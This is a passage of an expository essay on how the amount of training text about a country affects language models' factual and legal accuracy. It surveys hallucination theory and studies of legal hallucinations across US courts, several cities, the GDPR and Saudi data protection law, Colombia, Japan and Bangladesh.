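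These figures can be used to estimate how much of a model's capacity local law would take up. Storing a deadline that could fall on any of 365 days takes about 8.5 bits. A thousand such rules for each of 10,000 jurisdictions would take about 85 million bits, or 85 million parameters at 1 bit per parameter, plus some space for the names. That is well under a thousandth of the capacity of large open models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters.

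Local law shares a model's limited capacity with everything else the model learns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata would take a model with about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Training favours whatever improves prediction most often, regardless of how useful a fact is to somebody, and knowing a Bhutanese deposit rule almost never improves prediction.

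Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixing junk into the training text reduces a model's capacity for rare facts far more than for common ones. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for useful facts that appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for those that appeared 1,000 times.

In the same experiments, putting a special token at the start of every useful text reduced the loss for the rarer facts from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, because the models had learned to identify useful sources by the token. Adding a web address to each document has a similar effect, so labelling official gazettes and statute collections by source might help models learn more from the little text that some places have. Nobody seems to have tested this on real law.

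Adding the missing documents after pretraining may not be enough to make a model accurate about places its original training rarely covered. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes further training of models on documents with updated facts about places, people and other subjects. The strongest predictor of whether a model learned the new facts was how often the subject had appeared in its original training. The models learned almost nothing about rare subjects, and nothing at all about some of them.

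### How much text there is about each country

The most direct figures come from *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo 2's pretraining text, including alternative names such as "the U.S." The table shows four of the 215, with approximate populations added.

| Country | Mentions | Population | Mentions per resident |
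|---|---|---|---|
| China | 441 million | 1.4 billion | 0.3 |
| France | 211.5 million | 68 million | 3 |
| Brazil | 67.3 million | 212 million | 0.3 |
| Luxembourg | 6.8 million | 0.7 million | 10 |

France has three times as many mentions as Brazil but about a third of the people. Population is evidently a poor guide to the amount of text about a country, which may partly explain why WorldBench found such a weak correlation between population and error.

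A model's accuracy on a country's laws depends more on the total amount of text about the country than on the amount per resident, because a small country needs a deposit rule, a tax calendar and an employment code just as a large one does. Luxembourg has by far the most text per resident, but China has 65 times as many mentions in total.

Even the totals only roughly measure how much is written about a country, because a mention of a country need not state a fact about it. Some names are also ambiguous. "Georgia" may refer to a country, a US state or a person, and "Jordan" often refers to a basketball player.

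Most other counts come from image captions, which researchers have sorted by country more often than ordinary text. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports that the United States accounts for 14.59% of the captions that researchers could assign to a country in the English part of WIT, a collection drawn from Wikipedia. The equivalent share in web and social media collections is 13.55% in DataComp-1B, 16.30% in COYO-700M and 21.18% in RedCaps. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that English captions overrepresent the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and underrepresent African and South American countries. Japan is the most represented country in Japanese captions.

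The United States is not the top country in every caption collection. In CC12M, the top country is Iceland, with 10.24%, probably because of a quirk in how the collection was made. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that China is the most frequently named country in LAION-400M, with about 1.8 million captions, and that the United States is third. But only 23% of the images with "China" in the caption show a person. Many may be product photographs, from which a model would learn little about Chinese life or law.

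India is the most common location in text about culture in CulturaX, a large multilingual web collection. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) finds only one African and one South American location among the 50 most common in this text. There is little text about Africa in nearly every count, while which places rank highest depends on the collection and the counting method. There is also little text about South America, but models did about as well on Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's list questions for South America as for Europe, so a low count doesn't always mean low accuracy.

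None of these studies counts news separately. The closest figure comes from Almeida and colleagues' event lists, which cite news articles and have about 20 times as many entries for the United States as for the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Counting training text by language doesn't show how much of it is about each country. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of language datasets, finds that 89.2% of the Chinese-language records with a stated country are about China, but it does not attempt to assign English, French, Spanish or Arabic datasets to countries by language alone. A developer who doubles the amount of French text in a model's training may therefore add a lot of text about Paris and almost none about Bangui.

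### Why models guess about what they haven't learned

When a language model has not learned a fact, it often makes something up instead of saying so. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that part of the reason is statistical. Its result starts from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 30 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 30%.

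The same reasoning applies to training text. If many facts appear in it only once, it must leave out many others. A good predictor of text has to reserve some probability for these unseen facts. But it can't distinguish true unseen statements from plausible false ones, which outnumber them, so it sometimes generates false statements.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the result holds with 99% probability:

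hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. A model is calibrated in this formula's sense if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear about that often in text like its training data. This kind of calibration doesn't concern the confidence a model expresses to users.

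The result assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that the model can't work them out from a rule. A publication date, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), is arbitrary, but a sum is not. The result also assumes that the training text contains no errors and at most one fact per document, that there are far more possible falsehoods than facts, and that no unseen fact is especially likely. Real text breaks some of these assumptions, but errors in the training text should only make hallucination more common.

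Suppose the training text contains 1,000 facts about each of two places. For the well-documented place, 20 facts appear once and 980 appear 50 times on average. That makes 49,020 statements, 0.04% of which give a fact that appears only once. For the thinly documented place, 400 facts appear once and 600 appear four times on average. That makes 2,800 statements, 14% of which give a fact that appears only once. If a calibrated base model generates statements about each place, at least about 14% of those about the thinly documented place should be false, while the minimum for the well-documented place is close to zero.

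The formula divides by the number of statements, not by the 1,000 facts, so the shares are not 2% and 40%. Even if the other 600 facts about the second place appeared only twice each, the share would be 400 out of 1,600, or 25%. The 400 facts that appear once indicate how many other facts the text never mentions, and are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

For a single small place, 14% is an estimate, not a guarantee. With 2,800 statements, the last term of the formula is 7/√2,800, or 0.13, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 1%. The term for possible falsehoods can be even larger. A deadline of up to a year, counted in days, has 364 wrong answers for each right one, so that term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the formula no longer guarantees any errors. The bound is strongest for very large collections of facts with very many possible wrong answers. For individual places,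 it is more useful as an explanation of why thin text leads to errors.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In its example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The new version reduces the problem with deadlines because it subtracts only 2/364, or 0.5%, for the possible wrong answers. But its allowance for small samples is larger, so it guarantees no minimum error rate for a place with 2,800 statements.

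Neither version applies to a finished chatbot. After pretraining, developers train the base model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. This post-training can teach a model to abstain, but the model then loses the calibration that the theorem assumes. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates.

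"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten widely used tests it reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

Grading that rewards guessing over abstaining probably does the most harm in thinly documented places, where a guess is most likely to be wrong. If a model has a 30% chance of being right about a Bhutanese rule, the usual grading gives it an expected 0.3 points for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for errors accordingly. If the required confidence is 90%, the model loses 9 points for each error. Guessing about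 the Bhutanese rule then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6 points, so the model should abstain. If it has a 97% chance of being right about a Californian rule, answering still has an expected score of 0.7 points.

The models in Hung's second audit almost never refused to answer, even though most of their answers were wrong. They behaved as if they had never been penalised for guessing, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument, but the audit didn't test what caused this behaviour.

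### Other explanations for the gap

Some facts, such as unemployment figures, change from year to year, so the training text contains many values for the same country, and a model may give an old one. This would widen the gap if poorer countries' statistics changed faster or if agencies revised them more. Outdated values can't be the whole explanation, because Almeida and colleagues found large gaps on past events, whose details don't change. Naming a year in the WorldBench questions also made little difference.

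Models recall World Bank statistics unevenly, even though the tables cover almost every country. The amount of training text can still explain this, because a row in a table is only one appearance. News reports, company presentations and school textbooks repeat the figures for the United States and Germany many times, and presumably do so much less for Niger. WorldBench found larger gaps between countries than we would expect if appearing in an official table were enough for accurate recall.

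Calderon and colleagues raise a more serious challenge, arguing that the best models have stored nearly all the facts but fail to recall them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to where the fact appears and having it supply the missing words or answer a question about them. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the article, in two wordings and in both orders.

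By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts, but they could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference between popular and unpopular pages was mostly in recall. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Among the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% from the most viewed pages and 63.3% from the least viewed.

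Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests with a long introduction to help it, but as recalled only if it passed all four tests without an introduction. When nearly all facts pass the easier test, any gap between popular and unpopular pages will also be small. Developers are also especially likely to include Wikipedia in training, even its least viewed pages, while a small town's parking ordinance may not appear in any source that a model has trained on.

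Still, the finding changes the remedy. When Gemini 3 Pro could reason before answering, its recall of stored facts rose by 20.1 percentage points for unpopular pages and by 11.3 for popular ones. If a model has stored a Bhutanese rule, letting it reason for longer may bring the rule out without new training text. A tester could check whether the model has stored the rule by giving it the relevant section of the Act up to the figure. If the model completes the section correctly, and other tenancy laws have a different figure, it has probably stored the rule.

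Scarce training text may well be what makes recall poor, so the two aren't really competing explanations. A model has few ways to recall a fact that appears in only a few contexts. However, Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by page views, so they did not show that the amount of text causes the gap in recall.

Post-training could also create differences between places. If developers' questions and raters are mostly American, a model may learn to recall American facts well and to be appropriately cautious about them, but get no such training for Bhutan. Dolci, the collection of example conversations that *The Culture Funnel* examined, mentions a wider range of places than CulturaX does, but still few in South America. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same questions about many countries would show whether post-training widens the gap. This would be fairly easy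 because developers of open models often publish both versions.

### What would settle the question

Experiments show that the amount of training text affects accuracy on individual facts. Accuracy fell when Kandpal and colleagues removed training documents, and Lu and Zhang controlled how often each invented fact appeared. The evidence for real countries and jurisdictions is still correlational. Richer countries tend to have more text, but they also have more reliable statistics and more of the people who write the tests.

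Chan and colleagues came closest to testing countries directly. They trained small models to say which of two countries has the larger area or economy. Models trained on natural text at first named whichever country they had seen more often, so they would, for example, call France larger than Brazil. When the researchers evened out how often countries appeared, this tendency was much weaker and the models learned the right answers sooner. The experiment shows that uneven mentions can cause errors about countries, but it tested only comparisons between two countries.

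A better experiment would use a few hundred invented towns, each with the same number of local rules. The researchers would randomly assign each town to appear in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 documents, mix these into ordinary training text and train a model on the result. The rules would be equally difficult and would never change, so any difference in accuracy between the groups would come from the amount of text. At each level, half the towns could have varied documents and half could have copies of a single document. Testing the model before and after post-training, with and without an introduction to help it recall each rule, would show at which stage the differences arise.

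The same researchers could then test how well the result predicts accuracy for real places. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes a public index that counts exact copies of any sentence in OLMo 2's main pretraining text in about 30 milliseconds. The index misses reworded statements, so researchers would also need a count of documents that mention a place together with the answer, as Kandpal and colleagues had. If accuracy were the same for invented towns and real jurisdictions with the same amount of text, the amount of text would explain the gap. If the model were still less accurate about Bhutan than about an invented town with as many documents, something else would have to explain part of the gap.

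## How accuracy differs between legal systems

Laws are among the hardest facts about a place for a language model to get right. A nearly correct answer is usually useless, and laws differ between jurisdictions even though the language used to discuss them is much the same.

### Why legal facts are hard to learn

In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the example of a 16-year-old who buys an online membership to show how legal systems treat the same facts differently. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the child's guardian ratifies it. In California, the child may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the contract may need the consent of the child's legal representative, before or after the purchase. Texts about these rules share most of their vocabulary ("minor", "contract", "consent"), so a model has to learn which of several very similar statements applies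 in each place.

Legislatures often put general duties in a statute and leave deadlines, fees and forms to regulations, which a ministry can usually change more easily. In Saudi Arabia, for example, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach is in the implementing regulations, not in the data protection law itself. A model that has learned only the law will lack the deadline, and a model that has learned both may attribute the deadline to the law.

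In some countries, the applicable law also depends on a person's religion or community. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) describes Bangladesh's legal system as a mixture of common law from the British period, acts of parliament, Islamic law for personal status and customary law for indigenous communities. A question about divorce can therefore have more than one right answer even when it names Bangladesh.

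Laws also change in ways that are easy to miss. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a test of how models handle changing law, covers seven ways one legal act can affect another. A later act may repeal an earlier one completely or only for some purposes. It may also replace an earlier act without mentioning repeal, for example by setting new tax brackets. A correction may change a threshold that was wrong in the official text, and an extension may keep an act in force past its original end date. The old text usually stays online, and nothing in its wording shows that it no longer applies.

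In 2018, India amended its Specific Relief Act so that courts, which previously had discretion, should normally order a party to carry out a contract. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity in early 2026 on 60 contract disputes adapted from established cases, with the identifying details removed. On the 20 disputes about how contracts are made, accuracy was between 80% and 100%. On the ten about specific relief and the amendment, it was 70% for ChatGPT, 60% for Perplexity and 50% for Meta AI. Across all the disputes, 31.7% of Meta AI's answers were wrong but given with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10.

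John and colleagues suggest that models apply the old rule because judgments from before 2018 far outnumber texts about the new one. Ten disputes are too few to establish this, and part of the law was unsettled. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment applied only to later contracts, but recalled that ruling in 2024. If the explanation is right, though, having a lot of text about a legal system can be a disadvantage when most of it is out of date.

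Sources also differ in authority. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a blog post, a dissenting opinion, an agency's FAQ and a controlling statute can't support the same legal claim, even when all of them are real. A model may well have learned about a thinly documented jurisdiction mostly from a few blog posts.

### US federal courts

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure legal hallucinations systematically. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions about these cases. All four models are long out of date, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between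 courts are still instructive.

There were 14 kinds of question. The easiest were whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the opinion. Harder tasks included saying whether the court affirmed the lower court's decision and quoting from the opinion. The hardest included stating the facts of the case and its central holding (the legal principle that later courts take from it).

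The researchers checked answers to nine kinds of question against legal databases. For the other five, they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. The share of contradictions is a minimum for the hallucination rate, because contradictory answers can't both be true, but a model can also give the same wrong answer twice. On the questions checked against databases, the hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

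Dahl and colleagues report that hallucinations were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts. Much of this difference comes from questions that asked the models to name the court that decided a case. The prompt included the case's citation, and Supreme Court citations refer to a series of law reports that covers only that court, so the models were almost never wrong about Supreme Court cases. For a court of appeals they had to choose among 13 courts, and for a district court among 94.

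Without this question, GPT-4's results reverse. When the prompt included worked examples, its average hallucination rate on the five other kinds of question with an answer key at all three levels was 67% for the Supreme Court, 63% for the courts of appeals and 58% for the district courts. Refusals to answer are probably part of the reason, because Dahl and colleagues counted them as free of hallucination. When the prompt had no examples, GPT-4's hallucination rate on quotations was 31% for the Supreme Court and 0.1% for the lower courts. It can't have memorised thousands of obscure lower-court opinions, so it must usually have declined to quote them.

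The accuracy gap between Supreme Court and lower-court cases is still probably real. Even without the question about which court decided the case, the other three models did better on Supreme Court cases. When GPT-4 was asked for a case's central holding, it contradicted itself on 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals cases and 77% of district cases. There is no good evidence that the models knew less about the district courts than about the courts of appeals.

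Accuracy also varied between the courts of appeals, most of which cover a group of states called a circuit. The models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. They also did well on the Second, Third and First, which include New York, Pennsylvania and Maine respectively. They tended to do worst on circuits in the middle of the country. These courts all work in English and mostly apply the same federal law, so weak command of a language can't explain the differences.

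Guessing could explain some of the differences in accuracy. Dahl and colleagues found that models overused the best-known names when asked to identify a court or a judge. A model that answers "the Ninth Circuit" whenever it is unsure will be right about many Ninth Circuit cases without having stored anything about them.

The models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential circuit. Dahl and colleagues offer no explanation. One possible reason is that this court hears many challenges to federal agencies, and a case name that includes the Environmental Protection Agency doesn't identify the circuit the way one that includes the city of Los Angeles does.

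Models hallucinated far less often about roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases, as measured by how other cases cite them. They hallucinated most often about the oldest and newest cases and least often about those from 1953 to 1969. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that recall rises with the number of relevant documents.

The models also often failed to reject false assumptions. When the researchers asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, GPT-4 accepted the premise in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases. People without legal training are especially likely to ask questions with mistaken premises.

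*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) says models have improved "by leaps and bounds" since these tests, but notes that prominent law firms were still submitting court filings with hallucinations in April 2026.

### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

Curran and colleagues started from problems that people had posted on r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum, rather than from questions that few people ask a chatbot, such as who wrote a judicial opinion. They chose 100 posts, 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They rewrote each post as a short scenario and a question, and removed words that revealed a location, such as court names. This let them set the same problem in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, following a standard approach in comparative law.

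For each problem, the model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024. They ran every prompt ten times, because the wording varied even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and kept the most common response. This gave 900 responses, 300 for each city.

Two lawyers looked up the cited provisions and compared them with the models' summaries. They marked a summary as accurate if it was right in all essential respects, as a minor hallucination if it was right in most, and as a major hallucination otherwise. On the roughly one quarter of responses that both lawyers marked, their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

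| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hallucinations | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| All hallucinations, without "no law" responses | 50% | 61% | 68% |
| Major hallucinations | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Distinct laws cited | 37 | 78 | 62 |

The rates cover errors in the law that the models cited, not in their advice. Giving a tenant the right deadline but citing the wrong subsection counted as a minor hallucination. Major hallucinations are therefore more relevant to an ordinary user, and the relative gap is wider for them, with nearly twice as many for Sydney as for Los Angeles.

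The prompt allowed a model to respond that no written law applied, and 86 of the 900 responses did so. Curran and colleagues counted none of these as hallucinations, although wrongly telling a tenant that no law applies could mislead them as badly as inventing a rule. The table's second row excludes these responses. This barely changes the gaps between cities, because each city had about 30 of them, but it changes the ranking of the models. Gemini gave 75 of the 86, and without them its hallucination rate rises from 53% to 71%. The rates for GPT-4o and Claude stay between 52% and 56%.

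According to a statistical test, differences this large between cities would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treats the 900 responses as independent, although they are answers to only 100 problems. The choice of problems may also favour Los Angeles, because most people who post on r/legaladvice are presumably American and their problems arise under American law, even with the names of the courts removed.

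The results for Sydney suggest that the gap depends on whether national or state law applies. For employment, Sydney's hallucination rate was no higher than that of Los Angeles. Australian employment law is largely federal, and the models mostly cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across the country. They hallucinated in 39% of the 33 responses that cited it. Tenancy law is set by the states, and all 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales contained a hallucination.

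Curran and colleagues take this as a sign that models know less about the law of smaller jurisdictions, for which there is probably less training text. California's tenancy law is also state law, but California has 39 million people and New South Wales has 8 million. The comparison is imperfect because housing was the hardest subject in all three cities, and because Australia's mostly federal family law had a rate of 56%. The Act's title may also cause errors, since Victoria, South Australia and Ontario each have their own Residential Tenancies Act with different section numbers, and a model could easily mix them up.

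The way a place organises its law could also affect accuracy. Californian law is concentrated in a few large codes, and the models cited the Family Code alone 54 times. A family problem in London might involve the Children Act 1989, the Child Support Act 1991 or the Matrimonial Causes Act 1973. A model has an easier task if it only has to produce the name "Family Code". But London had the most distinct laws and Sydney had the most hallucinations, so this can't be the main explanation.

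Only 0.5% of the responses cited a law that doesn't exist. Nearly all the errors were about what a real law contains or which section contains it. For a given problem and city, all three models named the same law about 40% of the time but the same provision only 8% of the time. A user could therefore reasonably treat the name of the statute as a lead to follow up, but the section number is unreliable.

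As in WorldBench, asking a model the same question repeatedly gave some indication of which answers were wrong. Responses that a model gave more often across ten attempts were less likely to contain a hallucination, with a rank correlation of −0.89. This figure is based on ten averages, one for each possible number of identical responses, so it overstates how well repetition predicts whether a single answer contains a hallucination. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was weaker, at −0.60.

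### The GDPR and the Saudi data protection law

The three cities all have well-known laws in English. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) compared two laws that cover much the same subject but differ greatly in how much people have written about them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has 99 articles, and Saudi Arabia's recent Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) has 43, one of which an amendment has repealed.

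Alrajeh wrote 60 questions about each law and posed every question in both English and Arabic. In 24 of them, the model had to name the article that governs a given matter, such as the transfer of data abroad. In another 18, it had to say whether a particular article governs a particular matter, and the question cited the wrong article in half of these. The remaining 18 were trap questions, for which the right answer is that no such article exists. The instructions always allowed models to answer that there was no such article or that they were unsure.

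| Model | GDPR, direct questions | PDPL, direct questions | GDPR, all questions | PDPL, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% | 93% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% | 91% | 32% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% | 89% | 29% |

On the direct questions about the PDPL, the models made up an answer 60% to 77% of the time instead of abstaining. The language of the question made no consistent difference. Nemotron and Gemini were somewhat more accurate in English and GPT-OSS in Arabic, but all three differences were within the margin of error.

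Alrajeh concludes that reliability depends on the jurisdiction and not on the language. This is right about the language of the question, but the authoritative text of the PDPL is in Arabic, and presumably so is much of the commentary on it. If models train on relatively little Arabic text, that may be part of why they know so little about this law. Asking in English wouldn't help, because they lack the knowledge in either language.

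The trap questions tested whether models can recognise that a provision doesn't exist. The models recognised this for 89% of the GDPR traps but only 50% of the PDPL traps. Some traps asked which article of the PDPL sets a deadline that is actually in the implementing regulations, and the models wrongly named an article in six of nine responses. A company that relied on such an answer might still meet the 72-hour deadline, but it would be watching the wrong document for changes. Another trap asked about Article 32, which has been repealed, and two of four responses described what it supposedly covers. These two results come from only 13 responses.

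The models' stated confidence was nearly as high for made-up citations, at an average of 0.91, as for correct answers, at 0.95. A user who accepted only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 would have accepted 91% of the made-up citations.

On PDPL questions that had an answer, 40% of the models' wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. Random guesses in a law of 43 articles would be that close only about 14% of the time, so the models seem to have learned roughly how the law is laid out. They also made some wrong citations repeatedly, including 12 to Article 13, which covers the duty to inform people about the use of their data.

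Alrajeh also checked whether the models were borrowing article numbers from the GDPR. For example, Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to move their personal data to another provider, and the PDPL has no such right. In 15 responses to trap questions of this kind, no model gave the GDPR's number. The models apparently matched the question to the right law but made up a plausible article number within it, which is harder to notice than a number from a foreign law.

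Several limitations make it risky to generalise too far from these figures. All three models were free or open-weight, and they answered without search. Because of limits on free use, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses, and only 55 from Gemini, so Gemini's 40% on direct PDPL questions probably rests on about ten responses. The order of the questions was random, so the missing responses should make the results less precise but not biased. Only one person checked the answer key.

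Article numbers are also especially hard to recall. A model may know that the PDPL restricts transfers abroad without knowing that Article 29 does so, and people cite the GDPR by article number more than almost any other law. Models' knowledge of what the two laws require probably differs less than the scores in the table do. Even so, a difference between 94% and 7% for the same model is far too large for these limits to explain. It also shows that a rich and populous country, such as Saudi Arabia, can have thinly documented laws.

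### Newer models and other legal systems

Better models now do very well on some legal systems. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and other models on Chinese, Californian and German law. When a multiple-choice question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 answered correctly 99.6% of the time and Claude 98.3%, with hardly any difference between the three jurisdictions. The models' citations were much worse, scoring about 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong sources.

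The near-perfect accuracy is partly due to how Yang and colleagues built the test. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited suitable sources. That removed many of the questions that leading models get wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often such models fail on Chinese, Californian or German law in general.

Weaker models did show a gap between legal systems. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 95% on Chinese law, 90% on Californian law and 57% on German law. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger Chinese model, scored 96%, 86% and 73%. Llama 3.3, from the American company Meta, scored between 95% and 97% on all three. Germany is well documented, so a model's accuracy about a place probably also depends on what its developer chose to train it on.

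Models can know the rules but assign them to the wrong jurisdiction. In the test's hardest task, a model had to match each of three jurisdictions to the correct conclusion from a list. GPT-5.6 got all three right 44% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude. GPT-5.6 scored 98% when it only had to choose the correct set of three conclusions from a few combinations. Some of the drop may be due to the format, but the task resembles what a compliance officer does when comparing notice periods in eleven countries.

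The most thorough recent test of a less-studied country's law covers Colombia. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models without search on 1,042 questions in Spanish, which law students and the project's legal team wrote and specialists reviewed. The best model on multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1.

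The score measures how closely a written answer matches an expert's reference answer, so a correct answer loses marks if it leaves out a point or adds one. The result therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the written answers were wrong. In a sample of the answers, a team led by a legal expert judged 41.8% useful to a practising lawyer, while an automatic judge accepted only 8.8%. Still, the drop from multiple choice to written answers is probably partly real, because recognising the right rule among four is easier than producing it. Written answers are also closer to real use, since a tenant who asks a chatbot a question doesn't give it four options.

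Citations were again a weak point. GPT-5.4, used as an automatic judge, found that 53.2% of the legal provisions the models cited supported the claim, 45.2% existed but did not support it, and 1.6% did not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B. The human team checked a sample and found that GPT-5.4 had been harsher on its own answers than on most other models' answers.

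The hardest written questions were mostly about exact and recent facts. Of the ten hardest, four were about which article of a 2022 conciliation statute covers a particular matter, and three were about which judge issued a particular ruling. Models did better at explaining the difference between two legal concepts. Such differences change slowly, and textbooks discuss them at length.

Asking several models the same question is of limited use because they often make the same mistakes. When models got a Colombian multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model. Disagreement between models is still a good sign that something is wrong, but they may agree only because they make the same mistake.

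The kind of source also affects reliability. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their exam answers, and marked 66.9% of the mentions of precedents as hallucinations but only 14.8% of those of laws. Statutes are few, and many texts repeat them, whereas most court decisions get little attention. A model's score for a country may therefore depend heavily on whether the test asks about statutes or cases, and scores for two countries are hard to compare if their tests differ in this way.

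Like most tests of national law, the Colombian and Japanese studies didn't test a second country on equivalent questions, so they can't show how large the gap between countries is. Aftahee and colleagues, for example, gave four models 250 real questions from a Bangladeshi Facebook group where lawyers answer the public, and had three Bangladeshi lawyers assess the answers. The answers were often good, but some contained invented cases, wrong procedures or harmful advice. The lawyers rated OpenAI's model clearly higher than the others, while scores from a language model showed no difference between the four. A model that is unreliable on Bangladeshi law is presumably also unreliable at grading answers about it.

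Tests can also contain errors. *LegalBench.PT* (2025) has 4,723 questions on Portuguese law that GPT-4o produced from law exams. A lawyer reviewed some of them and found that 12% had wrong answers. If the rest have the same error rate, a model with perfect knowledge of Portuguese law would score about 88%, and a model that shared GPT-4o's mistakes could score higher.

Large parts of the world have few or no legal tests. Manrique and colleagues cite a review of 41 legal tests published from 2018 to 2026, of which only six covered Latin America, all on Brazil. In the same review, the best of five models scored 79.7% on bar exam questions from Bolivia, Colombia and Puerto Rico. South Asia has the Indian and Bangladeshi studies and *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), which mainly measures whether small models can use Bangladeshi law supplied in the prompt. Tests of African law,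 and of the law of small states such as Bhutan, are hard to find, if any exist.

Accuracy on these laws may well be lower than on the PDPL. Saudi Arabia is a large economy, and law firms have a strong commercial reason to explain its data protection rules to foreign companies. Few firms have a similar reason to write about residential tenancies in Bhutan. If a model names the right article of the Saudi law only 7% to 40% of the time, a model of similar strength would probably do no better on Bhutan's Tenancy Act.

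## When a model answers for the wrong country

A model can have learned a country's rules and still give the wrong answer to somebody who lives there. Suppose a user in Toronto asks "When is my tax return due?" without naming a country. If the model answers 15 April, it has given the US deadline. Most Canadians have until 30 April, and the model may well have stored that date too. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a magazine report of accountants correcting AI guidance that applied US tax rules to Canadians during the 2026 tax season.

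Answering for the wrong country is harder to detect than missing knowledge. The model recalls a real rule, so it will probably repeat the same answer each time, with high confidence and perhaps a genuine citation. A second model may give the same answer because it defaults to the same country. Repeating the question or comparing models is therefore unlikely to expose the mistake.

*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) asked four models about 420 questions whose best answer depends on the user's country, such as a request for reliable mobile carriers. When the models knew nothing about the user, about 10% of their answers were for the user's country, and most of the others assumed a Western one. When the prompt stated the country, 99.7% were for the right one. A language model marked the answers and judged only which country each one seemed to be for, so the result shows that models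 readily switch countries when told where the user is, but not that their answers are true.

### Measuring the pull of the United States

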